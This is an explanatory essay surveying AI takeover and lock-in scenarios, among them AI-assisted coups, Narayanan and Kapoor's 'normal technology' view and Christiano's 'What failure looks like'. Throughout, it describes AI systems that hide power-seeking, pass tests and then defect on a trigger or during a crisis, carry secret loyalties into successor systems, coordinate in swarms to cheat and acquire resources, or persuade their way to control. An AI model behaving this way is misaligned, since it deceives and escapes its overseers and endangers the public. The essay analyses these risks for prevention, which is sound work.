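A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. He might do it openly and for respectable reasons, such as saving lives in combat or keeping up with a rival country. Human soldiers may refuse an order to arrest the parliament, but AI soldiers will refuse only if somebody has trained them to, and the head of state may be able to prevent that training.

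The leaders of an AI company could also give their systems a secret loyalty. A military robot might pass every security test, serve the army for years and then turn on the government when the person it was secretly loyal to gave a signal. Since AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, one generation could pass the loyalty on to the next. Armed forces and ministries that bought their AI from the same company might then all depend on systems with the same secret loyalty.

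Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable AI. For example, a company's newest system might be better than any human at designing weapons, hacking, planning and persuasion, while only the company's executives and a handful of officials could use it. If AI research had sped up greatly, even a short lead could put them far ahead of everyone else. They could use the system to discredit opponents, win elections or build weapons in secret until nobody was strong enough to stop them.

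These methods can be combined. A president might use exclusive access to outmanoeuvre the courts and the opposition, then rely on loyal robots to put down protests. Some of this could happen through legal changes, so a country might lose its democracy without soldiers surrounding the parliament.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies train their systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks, and let outsiders check the systems for secret loyalties. They also recommend that companies share their most capable systems with several independent bodies, and that governments set rules for their own use of AI and buy systems for critical work from more than one supplier. If two companies supply the army's robots and one company's robots are secretly loyal to its leaders, those leaders would control only part of the army. Most of these measures would also help against AI that was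 loyal to nobody.

A commenter on the report argued that AI takeover and AI-assisted coups are closely connected. A person who attempts a coup with AI has to trust the AI with enormous power, and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI is misaligned, it can take power for itself. If it hands power to the plotter as instructed, alignment seems to have worked, but everyone else lives under a dictator.

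A successful plotter would have strong reasons to make the new regime last. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s able to copy his own mind and staff the entire Politburo, police and army with the copies. A later dictator might need little surveillance, because he could have new citizens, human or digital, designed to approve of him. MacAskill also expects people who seize power to be crueller and more narcissistic than average. A dictator might in principle think carefully about his values and eventually give power back, but he would never have to listen to anyone who disagreed with him.

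### Would the values stay fixed?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) doubts that immortality produces stable values. Companies, cities and nations can in principle last forever, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, yet it deteriorates as the systems around it change.

Resetting answers part of this objection, because an AI institution could restore its founders exactly as they were on the first day, which a company can't do. But a founder restored after a thousand years would know nothing about the world it had to judge, and learning enough to judge it might change the founder's values. An institution that stopped all progress could avoid most of this problem, which is why Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident about a stagnant civilisation on Earth that lasts for millions of years. Hanson's objection is stronger against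 a regime that also wants to grow, invent and spread through space.

Testing also has limits. An AI might behave well in every test and misbehave only when it saw something the testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an extremely large number. The paper suggests extra supervision whenever such an input appears, along with tools that read the system's internal workings. It argues that an institution willing to pay for readable AI could probably get it. The paper still calls this step less certain than the other two, because nobody has shown that the known sources of drift are the only ones.

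Values might also converge on their own. The authors accept that if careful thinkers would all eventually reach similar moral conclusions, founders could lock in a wide variety of values only by forbidding such thinking. This convergence would be somewhat reassuring if most institutions allowed philosophy, but a dictator who suspected that he was wrong would have an obvious reason to ban it.

### What if the copies share a fault?

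Voting works well only if the copies make their mistakes independently. Suppose each copy is still wrong 1% of the time, but a tenth of those mistakes come from a flaw that all copies share. Three copies then reach a wrong majority about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as independent copies would. Adding more copies cannot bring the rate below 0.1%, because the shared flaw makes every copy wrong at the same time.

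Copies of one mind are likely to share many flaws. An argument that misleads one of them will probably mislead the others, and a hacker who can break into one can probably break into all. Finnveden and colleagues consider it fair to assume that errors are independent for small hardware faults, but not for larger interference, and they name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about attacks on a dominant institution. The figures for voting therefore apply much more to damaged data than to bad judgment. Giving the copies different experiences would make their errors more independent, but their values would also be more likely to diverge.

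### Does competition ever end?

Karnofsky thinks technology could greatly weaken most of the forces that keep societies changing, including death, natural disasters and governments' inability to see what their citizens are doing. He considers competition between societies the force most likely to survive, since a government with perfect control at home can still lose a war. Hanson also stresses competition, and adds that even a power that ruled Earth for ages would meet competing alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

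Karnofsky suggests several ways in which competition might end. The first country to automate research might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months. The great powers might divide up the galaxy and agree to stay out of each other's territory, or defence might become easier than attack. The first possibility depends on how quickly AI can speed up its own development, and Hanson doubts it would be that fast. Aliens matter only for the longest lock-ins and would not threaten a regime that lasted a hundred million years.

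*AGI and Lock-in* claims that an institution could last for millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) finds it utopian to expect such agreement from rival countries under the stress of climate change. He remarks that if they did agree, the danger of AGI would result from something close to world peace.

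This is a good reason to doubt that governments will create a permanent institution by agreement. It is a weaker argument against lock-in in general, because a conqueror would not need the others to agree. Schliesser himself notes that most of MacAskill's historical examples of lasting values came from conquest. MacAskill adds that a single country could lock in its own regime and keep a stable share of world power. Two rivals could also sign a treaty and build all their military AI to obey it, if each could check the other's systems.

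Endless competition would not necessarily keep the future open either. Karnofsky describes a galaxy in which societies fight or outwork one another until the most aggressive and productive beings occupy nearly all of it. This result would be predictable even though nobody chose it and no single power enforced it. Karnofsky contrasts it with "true dynamism", in which the future stays diverse and unpredictable, perhaps because people deliberately kept it that way.

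### Feasible does not mean likely

Finnveden and colleagues mostly argue that lock-in is feasible and say much less about how likely it is. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that people could build a society that stays stable for a trillion years. But perhaps almost nobody would want to create an institution that they could not later change.

Karnofsky replies that the chance of lock-in accumulates over time, because a society that rejects it can still accept it later but may never be able to reverse that choice. If the chance were 0.1% each year, it would reach 63% after a thousand years and more than 99% after five thousand. These figures depend heavily on the yearly chance staying the same. If it started at 0.1% and halved every century, the total would never exceed about 18%. But for the yearly chance to keep falling, something would have to keep making lock-in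 harder, and Finnveden and colleagues point out that such lasting protection would itself be a modest kind of stability.

MacAskill argues from history that people who can entrench themselves usually try. Between 1209 and 1229, for instance, a crusade called by Pope Innocent III killed about 200,000 people to wipe out the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It succeeded, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. MacAskill expects AI to strengthen the motive to entrench power, because rulers who could live indefinitely would have more to gain from staying in power and more to lose from sudden change. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in how good the long-run future is, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

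That estimate is a personal judgment. The historical cases are good evidence that powerful people will want lock-in, but not that anyone will achieve it, since nearly every regime that tried to make itself permanent has failed. Karnofsky says he is far from confident in his own reasoning on the subject. Schliesser also questions MacAskill's belief that technology will lock in values at all, noting that the invention of writing greatly increased the variety of ideas. Entrenchment for a few generations seems a realistic danger, since it needs little more than loyal AI and a weak opposition. Lock-in for millions of years is much more speculative, because every protection would have to work under conditions that nobody can test.

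### Should anything be locked in?

People who fear a permanent tyranny might want to ban tyranny permanently, but that ban would also be a lock-in. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox", because people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to stop somebody from locking in far more. Karnofsky thinks locking in human rights could be good, although the general idea of lock-in frightens him.

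Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every kind of change except those people endorse, such as change through voting or moral reflection. It might keep elections fair for a million years without deciding who wins. MacAskill wants humanity to spend centuries in a "long reflection", safe from disaster and free to debate what a good society would be, before it does anything irreversible. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes him as writing that if lock-in is coming anyway, people should push for open-minded values, but that removing the risk altogether would be even better.

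Hanson thinks this solution could itself cause lock-in, because a body strong enough to protect the long reflection, or to stop countries from competing too hard, would also be strong enough to impose its own values. He suspects that many people favour such bodies because they believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose in open competition, though he acknowledges that MacAskill is less sure of current values. Hanson also doubts that expert debate has done much to change values in the past, so he expects less from the long reflection.

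Schliesser advises staying off "team lock-in" entirely. He argues that the people who tried to fix values for ever have usually been conquerors and religious monopolists, and that nobody has authorised philosophers to legislate for humanity. He would prefer practices and institutions that prevent empire and sustain cultural diversity. But those would also have to last, or the next empire would destroy them, so his position may be closer to that of Finnveden and colleagues than it appears.

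The disagreement is easier to settle for some bans than for others. A single AI able to enforce a ban on tyranny everywhere could also decide what counted as tyranny, and a mistake in its first instructions could last as long as the AI did. Requiring armies to buy AI from several suppliers, or forbidding any system to obey one person alone, would make tyranny harder without creating a permanent enforcer. *AI 2040* similarly aims to spread power among many holders. Such rules are weaker because a determined government could repeal them, but people could also correct their flaws.

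Forethought's *Better Futures* lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways of keeping humanity's options open. For example, a ban on armies loyal to one person might expire after thirty years unless parliaments renewed it. Each generation could then correct the wording, but an aspiring dictator would know when the renewal vote was due and could prepare to block it.

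## The view that AI will spread slowly and stay under human control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute the assumption that AI will gain influence over armies, ministries and companies once it is capable enough. Many scenarios make this assumption, because takeover and lock-in both require AI to have that influence. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but took decades to do so and remained under human control.

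Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change even if the technology advances quickly. This view is easy to confuse with doubt about what AI can do, which people who expect the OECD's stalled-progress scenario hold and which the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* treats separately as the "mirage" view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that readers warmed to their essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, since their argument never depended on AI progress stalling. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect capabilities to improve quickly.

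Many AI researchers also expect a long delay between AI's capability and its effects, though their estimates of that delay are shrinking. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected gap between machines outperforming people at every task and the full automation of labour fell from 104 years in the 2022 survey to 69 years in the 2023 survey.

### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages in the development and spread of AI. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, often after firms, habits and laws have changed. A laboratory can speed up invention without much affecting diffusion.

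"AI as Normal Technology" illustrates the gap between a method and a useful product with a tool for predicting sepsis that the software company Epic sold to hospitals. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting infections that doctors had already found. Mistakes like this are hard to catch without trying a system in the real world, which takes time when errors have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing.

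Organisations also have to change before they benefit from a new technology. The economist Paul David found that electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. An AI system also can't simply read much of what people in a modern company know, because that knowledge isn't written down.

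A company can release an AI model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, without any new wiring, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that having access to a tool is different from using it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users tried one on any given day. These figures are good evidence that access can far exceed use, but they predate the AI agents of 2026.

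In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes the claim that AI will spread slowly. One reason to doubt the claim is that sufficiently capable AI could help reorganise a company, which electricity could not do for a factory, or learn a job much as a new employee does. Entrepreneurs could also build new firms around AI, and older firms would have to follow or lose their customers.

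A more serious problem is that takeover does not depend on how quickly the average organisation adopts AI. An AI company can use its own systems long before hospitals do, and an army that fears a rival may also adopt them early. In *AI 2027*, the decisive events happen inside one company and a few government offices while most of the economy is still catching up. Slow diffusion would reduce the number of systems a hostile AI could control, but it would not prevent a few important institutions from trusting AI too much.

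### Why intelligence is not the same as power

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin's power depended on the office he held and on people who obeyed him. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

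In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) gives the example of new medical treatments, which often need trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years. Other limits are mathematical. Weather is chaotic, so no amount of intelligence will produce a precise forecast for a day a year from now. Narayanan thinks a surprising number of tasks have similar limits, and that people are already close to them.

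He also objects to comparing AI with people who have no tools. A visitor from the ancient world would think modern people superintelligent because of their tools, although human brains are no better now than they were then. AI is another tool, so the comparison should be between AI acting alone and people using AI. He and Kapoor therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

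If correct, the second prediction would undermine much of the race ending in *AI 2027*, where Agent-5 gains most of its power through persuasion. Scott Alexander objected that nothing in evolution would have pushed human forecasting to the highest possible level. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends more on tools and training than on biology. But their comparison assumes that people's tools serve their interests. A general who checks one AI's advice with another copy of the same misaligned system gains very little protection.

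Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want people to control AI without relying on alignment, by limiting a system's authority and checking its work, much as a crane operator directs a machine far stronger than any person. They think this is possible without scientific breakthroughs. *AI 2027* agrees for weaker systems but expects such controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

The claim that people will stay in control is also partly a recommendation. Narayanan considers a future in which AI runs companies and hires and fires people already dystopian, whether or not the AI is aligned, and says that avoiding it will take policy and politics. He also warns researchers that they could gradually give up control by treating AI agents as black boxes, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Slow adoption would give people more time to notice and resist, but gradual disempowerment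 can also take decades, so the view is a much stronger argument against a rapid takeover than against a gradual one.

### Resilience rather than one feared scenario

Slow adoption gives little protection against misuse, because criminals can use AI in attacks without the reorganisation that companies need to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) and argue separately for resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

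They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Governments could restrict nuclear weapons partly because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, since its basic techniques are widely known and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would have to require licences, then restrict open models, then perhaps control research. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat the system.

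Defences against many kinds of attack would be useful even if the feared scenario never happened. Automated tools have been better than people at finding certain software flaws for years, and defenders have used them to their advantage. Governments could now help schools, hospitals and power grid operators do the same with AI. They could also screen orders for synthetic biological material, which would make an attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US government has done little of this, because it requires many agencies and industries to cooperate.

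The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI's effect on jobs but thinks the technology's unpredictable dangers may justify restricting what companies can release. The argument for resilience is strongest when people survive the first failure and learn from it, as they did after early computer worms. After a takeover, they might have no chance to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor are open to some restrictions, and think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

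Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to offer their own scenario for 2035 or 2045. They think detailed scenarios make sense only for people who believe that technology largely determines what society does, a position consistent with their emphasis on human choice. Without a scenario, however, officials have less to plan around and critics have fewer dated predictions to check. The *AI 2027* team regards its absence as a weakness.

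### What the American economy showed in 2026

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1% in a year, at the low end of the range for the previous two years. That month the economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Furman estimated that spending on building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, but this estimate does not measure the benefit of using AI.

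In December, International Business Times reported that employees' pay and benefits had fallen in the third quarter to 49.6% of gross domestic income, which is all the income earned from production in the country. If the trend held, 2026 would be the first year since records began in 1929 in which the share was below half. *Resolving the automation paradox* gives a figure of 58.4% for 2019, but it uses a different definition, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

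| Evidence | Under slow adoption | Under gradual disempowerment | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour up 2.1% in a year | Ordinary growth while firms learn to use AI | Ordinary growth at first, then much faster growth as AI replaces people | The business cycle, other investment, measurement error |
| AI's productivity gains "debatable and not large" | Small gains for years, as with electricity | Small gains until AI can do whole jobs | Gains that statistics miss, or AI that is less useful than it looks |
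| Employee pay at 49.6% of income | A modest fall, which could reverse as demand for workers grows | An early part of a long decline | High profits, import taxes, or more income going to replace worn-out equipment |

The productivity figures fit slow adoption well, but they don't rule out the early years of gradual disempowerment. The estimate of working hours for 2024 implied that generative AI had raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which would be hard to separate from normal changes in growth.

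The pay figure looks more worrying, but a fall from 50% to 49.6% requires pay to grow only 0.8% less than total income, which could happen in one very profitable year. Data centres could also reduce the share without replacing any workers, because gross domestic income includes the money needed to replace equipment, and AI chips wear out or become obsolete quickly. Workers' share was already falling between 1987 and 2019, so AI can't be the only cause.

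Employment is a better test. Narayanan and Kapoor report evidence from Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that unemployment was below 5% and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. If AI were already replacing people on a large scale, those jobs should have been among the first to shrink. A falling pay share alongside steady employment looks more like an investment boom. This could change as AI improves, and these figures would give little warning of a rapid takeover that began inside an AI company.

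### What the view has to explain

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with three *AI 2027* authors. Both sides agreed that AI is a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", which they defined as systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans. They also thought AI might saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still fail to book a flight reliably in 2029.

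They also agreed that AI would not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. In mathematics, this forecast failed within about a year. AI systems produced hundreds of new results, and in November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with AI. Both sides were wrong, although the *AI 2027* side had only narrowly agreed with the forecast.

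Narayanan attributes the contrast between such feats and modest economic effects partly to unreliability. An agent with 70% accuracy might complete the same 70% of tasks every time, so a company could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, which would make it much harder to use unsupervised. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. He concluded that an agent could, for now, have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings, and running without people.

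Another reason, he says, is that AI has sped up only some of the work. Software engineers decide what to build, write the code, and take responsibility for delivering and maintaining it. Writing code was perhaps a third of the job. If AI made that third instantaneous and changed nothing else, the job would still take two thirds as long, so engineers would be only 1.5 times as productive. This limit disappears if AI also learns to do the other two thirds.

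Whether AI will spread slowly and stay under human control depends on what Kapoor and colleagues call a "growing chasm" between tasks with answers that are easy to check and open-ended ones. Proofs are easy to check. Writing a research paper is more open-ended, and expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote for one of the group's evaluations. In July 2026, Narayanan said language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. Results since then make this claim hard to defend for mathematics, but they are weaker evidence about whether AI could run a hospital or win a war.

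Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, accepts much of this view. He thinks current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and notes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. Yet he expects superintelligence by 2030. He argues that AI research has many easily checked measures, and that improvements found using them often prove useful elsewhere. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to work for images and much else.

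Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement in a laboratory would not by itself supply real-world experience. They believe strong AGI could come only from a long process of using AI and correcting its mistakes. But they admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and that their framework will have failed if companies build and deploy strong AGI within a decade. They and *AI 2027* agree that rapid progress made in secret could be catastrophic, because nobody outside the company would have time to adapt or object.

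## Where the rapid and gradual scenarios differ in their assumptions

Besides their speed, rapid and gradual takeover scenarios usually differ in their assumptions about what goals AI systems have, how many of those systems matter and what people could do about them. The table gives the usual form of each scenario, though individual writers depart from it on almost every row.

| Assumption | Rapid takeover | Gradual takeover |
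|---|---|---|
| Pace of capability growth | AI automates AI research and goes far beyond human level within months | Small, steady improvements are enough |
| Number of leading AI systems | One, or a few that make a deal | Many, spread across companies, governments and homes |
| Whether AI systems seek power | Yes, and they hide it | Not necessarily |
| Whether they cooperate | Yes, at least enough that none exposes the others | Not needed, because competition between their owners drives the process |
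| Whether aligning each system would prevent it | Yes, though a few people could still use obedient AI to seize power | Perhaps not, because a system can serve its owner while the public loses influence |
| How visible the loss is | Hidden until late, then obvious | Each step is visible, but people dispute what the steps add up to |
| Point of no return | Within a short period, probably before the takeover is obvious | Somewhere in a stretch of years, with no agreed date |
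| Defence most likely to work | Secure laboratories, close monitoring and a way to stop development | Agreements between competitors, broad ownership and decisions reserved for people |

The gradual scenario assumes less about AI but more about people. It could happen whether AI progress is fast or slow, and even if AI systems have no goals of their own. But it requires competition to keep pushing companies and governments in the same direction for years without anyone stopping it. The rapid scenario requires AI that can plan, deceive and defeat all opposition, but people only have to fail to stop it during a few critical months.

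AI systems that seek power could also take over gradually, as Eisenpress (2024) describes in *Gradual AI Disempowerment*. A company might give its AI manager an open-ended goal such as increasing sales, and more power would make that goal easier to achieve. Eisenpress compares the process to elected leaders who became dictators by removing checks and balances bit by bit. Monitoring AI systems for hidden plans would help against this kind of gradual takeover, but not against the kind Kulveit and colleagues describe, which involves no hidden plans.

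A rapid takeover would probably require AI agents to work together against their developers' wishes, and there is already some evidence that they can. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes swarms of agents that coordinated in the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. In a gradual takeover, people would lose influence even if AI systems competed fiercely with one another.

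The point of no return is hard to date in either scenario. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes several dates that people confuse, including when human decisions can no longer change the outcome and when AI is clearly in charge. These two dates are about two and a half years apart in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz also expects people to lose the ability to change course over a period, even in a rapid takeover, so any single date is a simplification.

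A defence against one scenario may be useless against the other. Even if a company isolated its AI systems and caught every attempt at deception, its customers would still replace their office staff with AI. A tax on capital would spread the gains from AI more widely, but it wouldn't stop a rogue system from copying itself to other computers.

Rejecting one assumption also doesn't refute a whole scenario. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said he could drop almost every aggravating factor in his talk and some risk would remain.

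### Clarke and Martin's typology

In 2021 Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven takeover scenarios that AI safety researchers had proposed. Christiano wrote three of them, including both parts of his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Clarke and Martin found that three variables were enough to distinguish the scenarios: whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and how the systems' goals go wrong.

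An AI system can end up with the wrong goal in two ways. In outer misalignment, developers train the system towards the wrong target, such as fewer reported crimes, and it learns to pursue that target. In inner misalignment, the system picks up a different goal during training, such as avoiding being switched off, and may pursue it even if the developers chose a good target.

| Scenario | Capability growth | Systems that take over | Misalignment | How the loss becomes irreversible |
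|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden | One | Outer or inner | An intelligence explosion puts one system beyond all opposition |
| Flash economy | Sudden | Many | Outer: maximising production | AI systems divide up the world and defend their factories |
| *What failure looks like*, part I | Gradual | Many | Outer: targets that are easy to measure | No single moment |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Gradual | Many | Outer: making the world look good to people | AI systems control what people see, then kill or disempower them |
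| Production Web | Gradual | Many | Outer: maximising production | AI systems use up resources people need, and nobody can stop them |
| *What failure looks like*, part II | Gradual | Many | Inner | Many systems fail together during a crisis |
| Soft takeoff with a decisive advantage | Gradual | One | Outer or inner | One system pulls ahead of all its rivals |

Each variable has two values, which makes eight combinations, and these scenarios cover seven. The missing combination is a sudden jump that produces several powerful systems, each with unintended goals it picked up in training. *AI 2027*, published four years later, comes close to this combination because its American and Chinese systems are both misaligned and make a deal.

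The AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed both the flash economy and a slower version, the Production Web. In each, AI systems try to maximise production and eventually use up water, oxygen or other things people need to survive. The slower version gives people more opportunities to improve alignment or regulation, but the result is the same if they don't use them.

Scenarios that unfold at the same speed can also end differently. If developers choose a target close to what people want, an AI system has to be very capable before it can meet the target while making life worse, so the point of no return comes later. Clarke and Martin guessed that in the scenario in part I of Christiano's essay, there was perhaps an even chance that AI would leave some people alone, though without much power. With a cruder target such as production, they thought human extinction was the only likely outcome. But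 cruder targets also tend to cause more accidents along the way, which could warn people. Better training might therefore give people more time but fewer of the warnings they would need to use it well.

Researchers at the time did not see a sudden takeover by one system as the main danger. In a survey by Clarke and two colleagues, AI safety and governance researchers assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each cause was. On average, they gave brain-in-a-box superintelligence 16%, part I of *What failure looks like* 18%, and part II 16%. War, misuse and other causes made up the rest.

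### A fast takeoff with a slow handover

Suppose an AI company's systems go from human level to far above it in six months, and every safeguard works. The systems obey the elected government. From the first year, they could run hospitals and courts better than people can, but law and habit keep people in charge. Over the next fifteen years, voters hand over hospital management, then tax policy, then appeals in the courts. Each change wins a clear majority and makes life better. When a new party wants to take some of these powers back, it finds that hardly anyone under forty has ever run a hospital or decided an appeal.

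This story takes only its pace of capability growth from the rapid scenario. The laboratory defences succeed, but people still lose control. The fast takeoff matters because it changes how quickly workers lose their bargaining power. In a slow takeoff, this might take decades. Here AI can replace nearly all of them within a year, so for the next fifteen years they have little leverage except their votes. They would need to use those votes early, while the government still has to listen to them.

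In Critch's flash economy, a similar process takes about two years. In the first year, many people get free housing, food and even luxury goods. By the second, they depend on the machine economy, and any country that tries to slow down quickly falls behind. The AI systems also influence the news to make people feel good about the changes, so it is doubtful that people are giving up control willingly.

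### Growing dependence with a sudden break

*What failure looks like* combines the opposite speeds. Part I begins with the fact that trial and error works best for goals people can measure quickly. An AI system can easily learn to reduce reported crime, for example by discouraging complaints, but learning to prevent crime is much harder. People correct such problems until the corrections become too complicated, then hand that work to AI as well. Meanwhile, many people are getting richer, and well-informed people can reasonably disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

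Part I therefore depends on misaligned AI, unlike the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If each system really tried to prevent crime, this failure would not occur, though the police might still end up needing very few people.

Like the deceptive systems in the rapid scenario, some AI systems in part II seek influence and behave well while they are weak. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he thought it very plausible that it would by default.

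In one hypothetical case, a country has relied on AI for its power grid, ports and police for twelve years when a war begins. A cyberattack exposes some of the systems to conditions absent from their training, and their failures disrupt others. Until then, influence-seeking systems gained most by behaving well, since people could replace any system that didn't. Once people can no longer restore order without them, those systems gain more by securing power for themselves after the crisis. They wouldn't need to plot or even communicate, because the same shock would change all their incentives at once.

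The breakdown might take a week, but the country could have passed the point of no return years earlier, when it lost the ability to run its grid and ports without AI. Trained staff and manual controls could prevent this, but the country would have to fund them even in years when nothing went wrong. Christiano also warned that if people fix small failures very well, they may never have the medium-sized accident that would convince them to fund these safeguards.

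A takeover could happen without a visible disaster. Military leaders might give an order that automated institutions don't carry out, then have to rely on those same institutions to respond.

### Did Christiano change his mind?

Christiano opened his 2019 essay by saying that failure would probably not look like a powerful AI taking its creators by surprise. He seemed to reverse this view in November 2026, when he warned of a possible takeover within a year, in a scenario that begins with AI agents gaining control of the company that built them.

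Christiano's essay had already allowed for this possibility. If takeoff was fast enough, he would expect something closer to the stereotype, with essentially the same problems arising inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. The 2026 scenario, as Häggström summarises it, fits that description well. Mowshowitz also thinks it is remarkably close to what Christiano might have described in 2016, apart from the timing. Christiano's account of how people could lose control seems to have changed much less than his view of how soon it could happen.

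Christiano seems to have become more pessimistic overall. Bergal (2019) interviewed him for *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* because he was relatively hopeful. He said then that people who were not yet worried might become worried as AI approached human level. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he guessed that failing to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure measures lost potential over the whole future, so it isn't directly comparable with his 2026 estimate of takeover risk over a single year. Still, a risk of around 10% in one year would be hard to reconcile with his earlier estimate unless he thought most of the danger would soon be over, or that a takeover would leave much of the future's value intact.

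Christiano also told Patel in 2026 that risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough to detect emerging problems and respond appropriately. The best explanation is that circumstances changed most, as AI progress sped up and institutions didn't keep up.

### Does more power for AI mean less for people?

AI could become much more powerful without people losing anything. Bales separates two meanings of power that people often confuse when arguing about takeover. Power-to is the ability to do things, and power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to, and so do the patients. The standard argument that AI will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, is about power-to, so it doesn't follow that people will have less power.

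Bales describes three ways people might lose out to AI. It could dominate them by holding illegitimate power over them, incapacitate them so that they couldn't build good lives, or disenfranchise them so that humanity had little influence over the direction of civilisation. These losses can occur separately. If AI left Earth to people and settled the rest of the galaxy, people might live very well but have no say in most of what happened.

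How many resources an AI system needs depends largely on how broad its goals are. A system that advises on one share trade within the next minute needs few, but one that tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, can always use more, including resources that people need to live.

An AI system would also need a reason to control people. A system that is too weak can't control them, and one that is strong enough may have no use for human labour and nothing to fear from human resistance. Bales calls the range of capability between these extremes the "Goldilocks zone", and he is unsure whether it exists. Even within this zone, an AI system might prefer trade to force, because people could retaliate with the help of other AI systems. A system above the zone could still ruin people's lives by taking their resources, without controlling anybody.

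These conditions are a good reason to doubt that powerful AI would inevitably attack people, but they are much less reassuring about a gradual takeover. Bales deliberately focuses on AI that actively seizes power, whereas in the gradual scenario people hand it over. They may even do so through trade, since each purchase of an AI service can be worthwhile while the buyers become more dependent. Bales considers the most extreme assumptions about AI capabilities and goals speculative and the likelihood of takeover unsettled.

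### The two questions that matter most

The choice between the scenarios turns mostly on how fast AI accelerates AI research, and on whether people can and will change course.

Faster research would favour a few leading systems, leave less time to test them and make events inside AI companies more important. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, argues that disagreement about the immediate risk is mostly about takeoff speed. Many people who are not especially worried expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Both think their estimates are close enough that society needs a serious plan either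 way.

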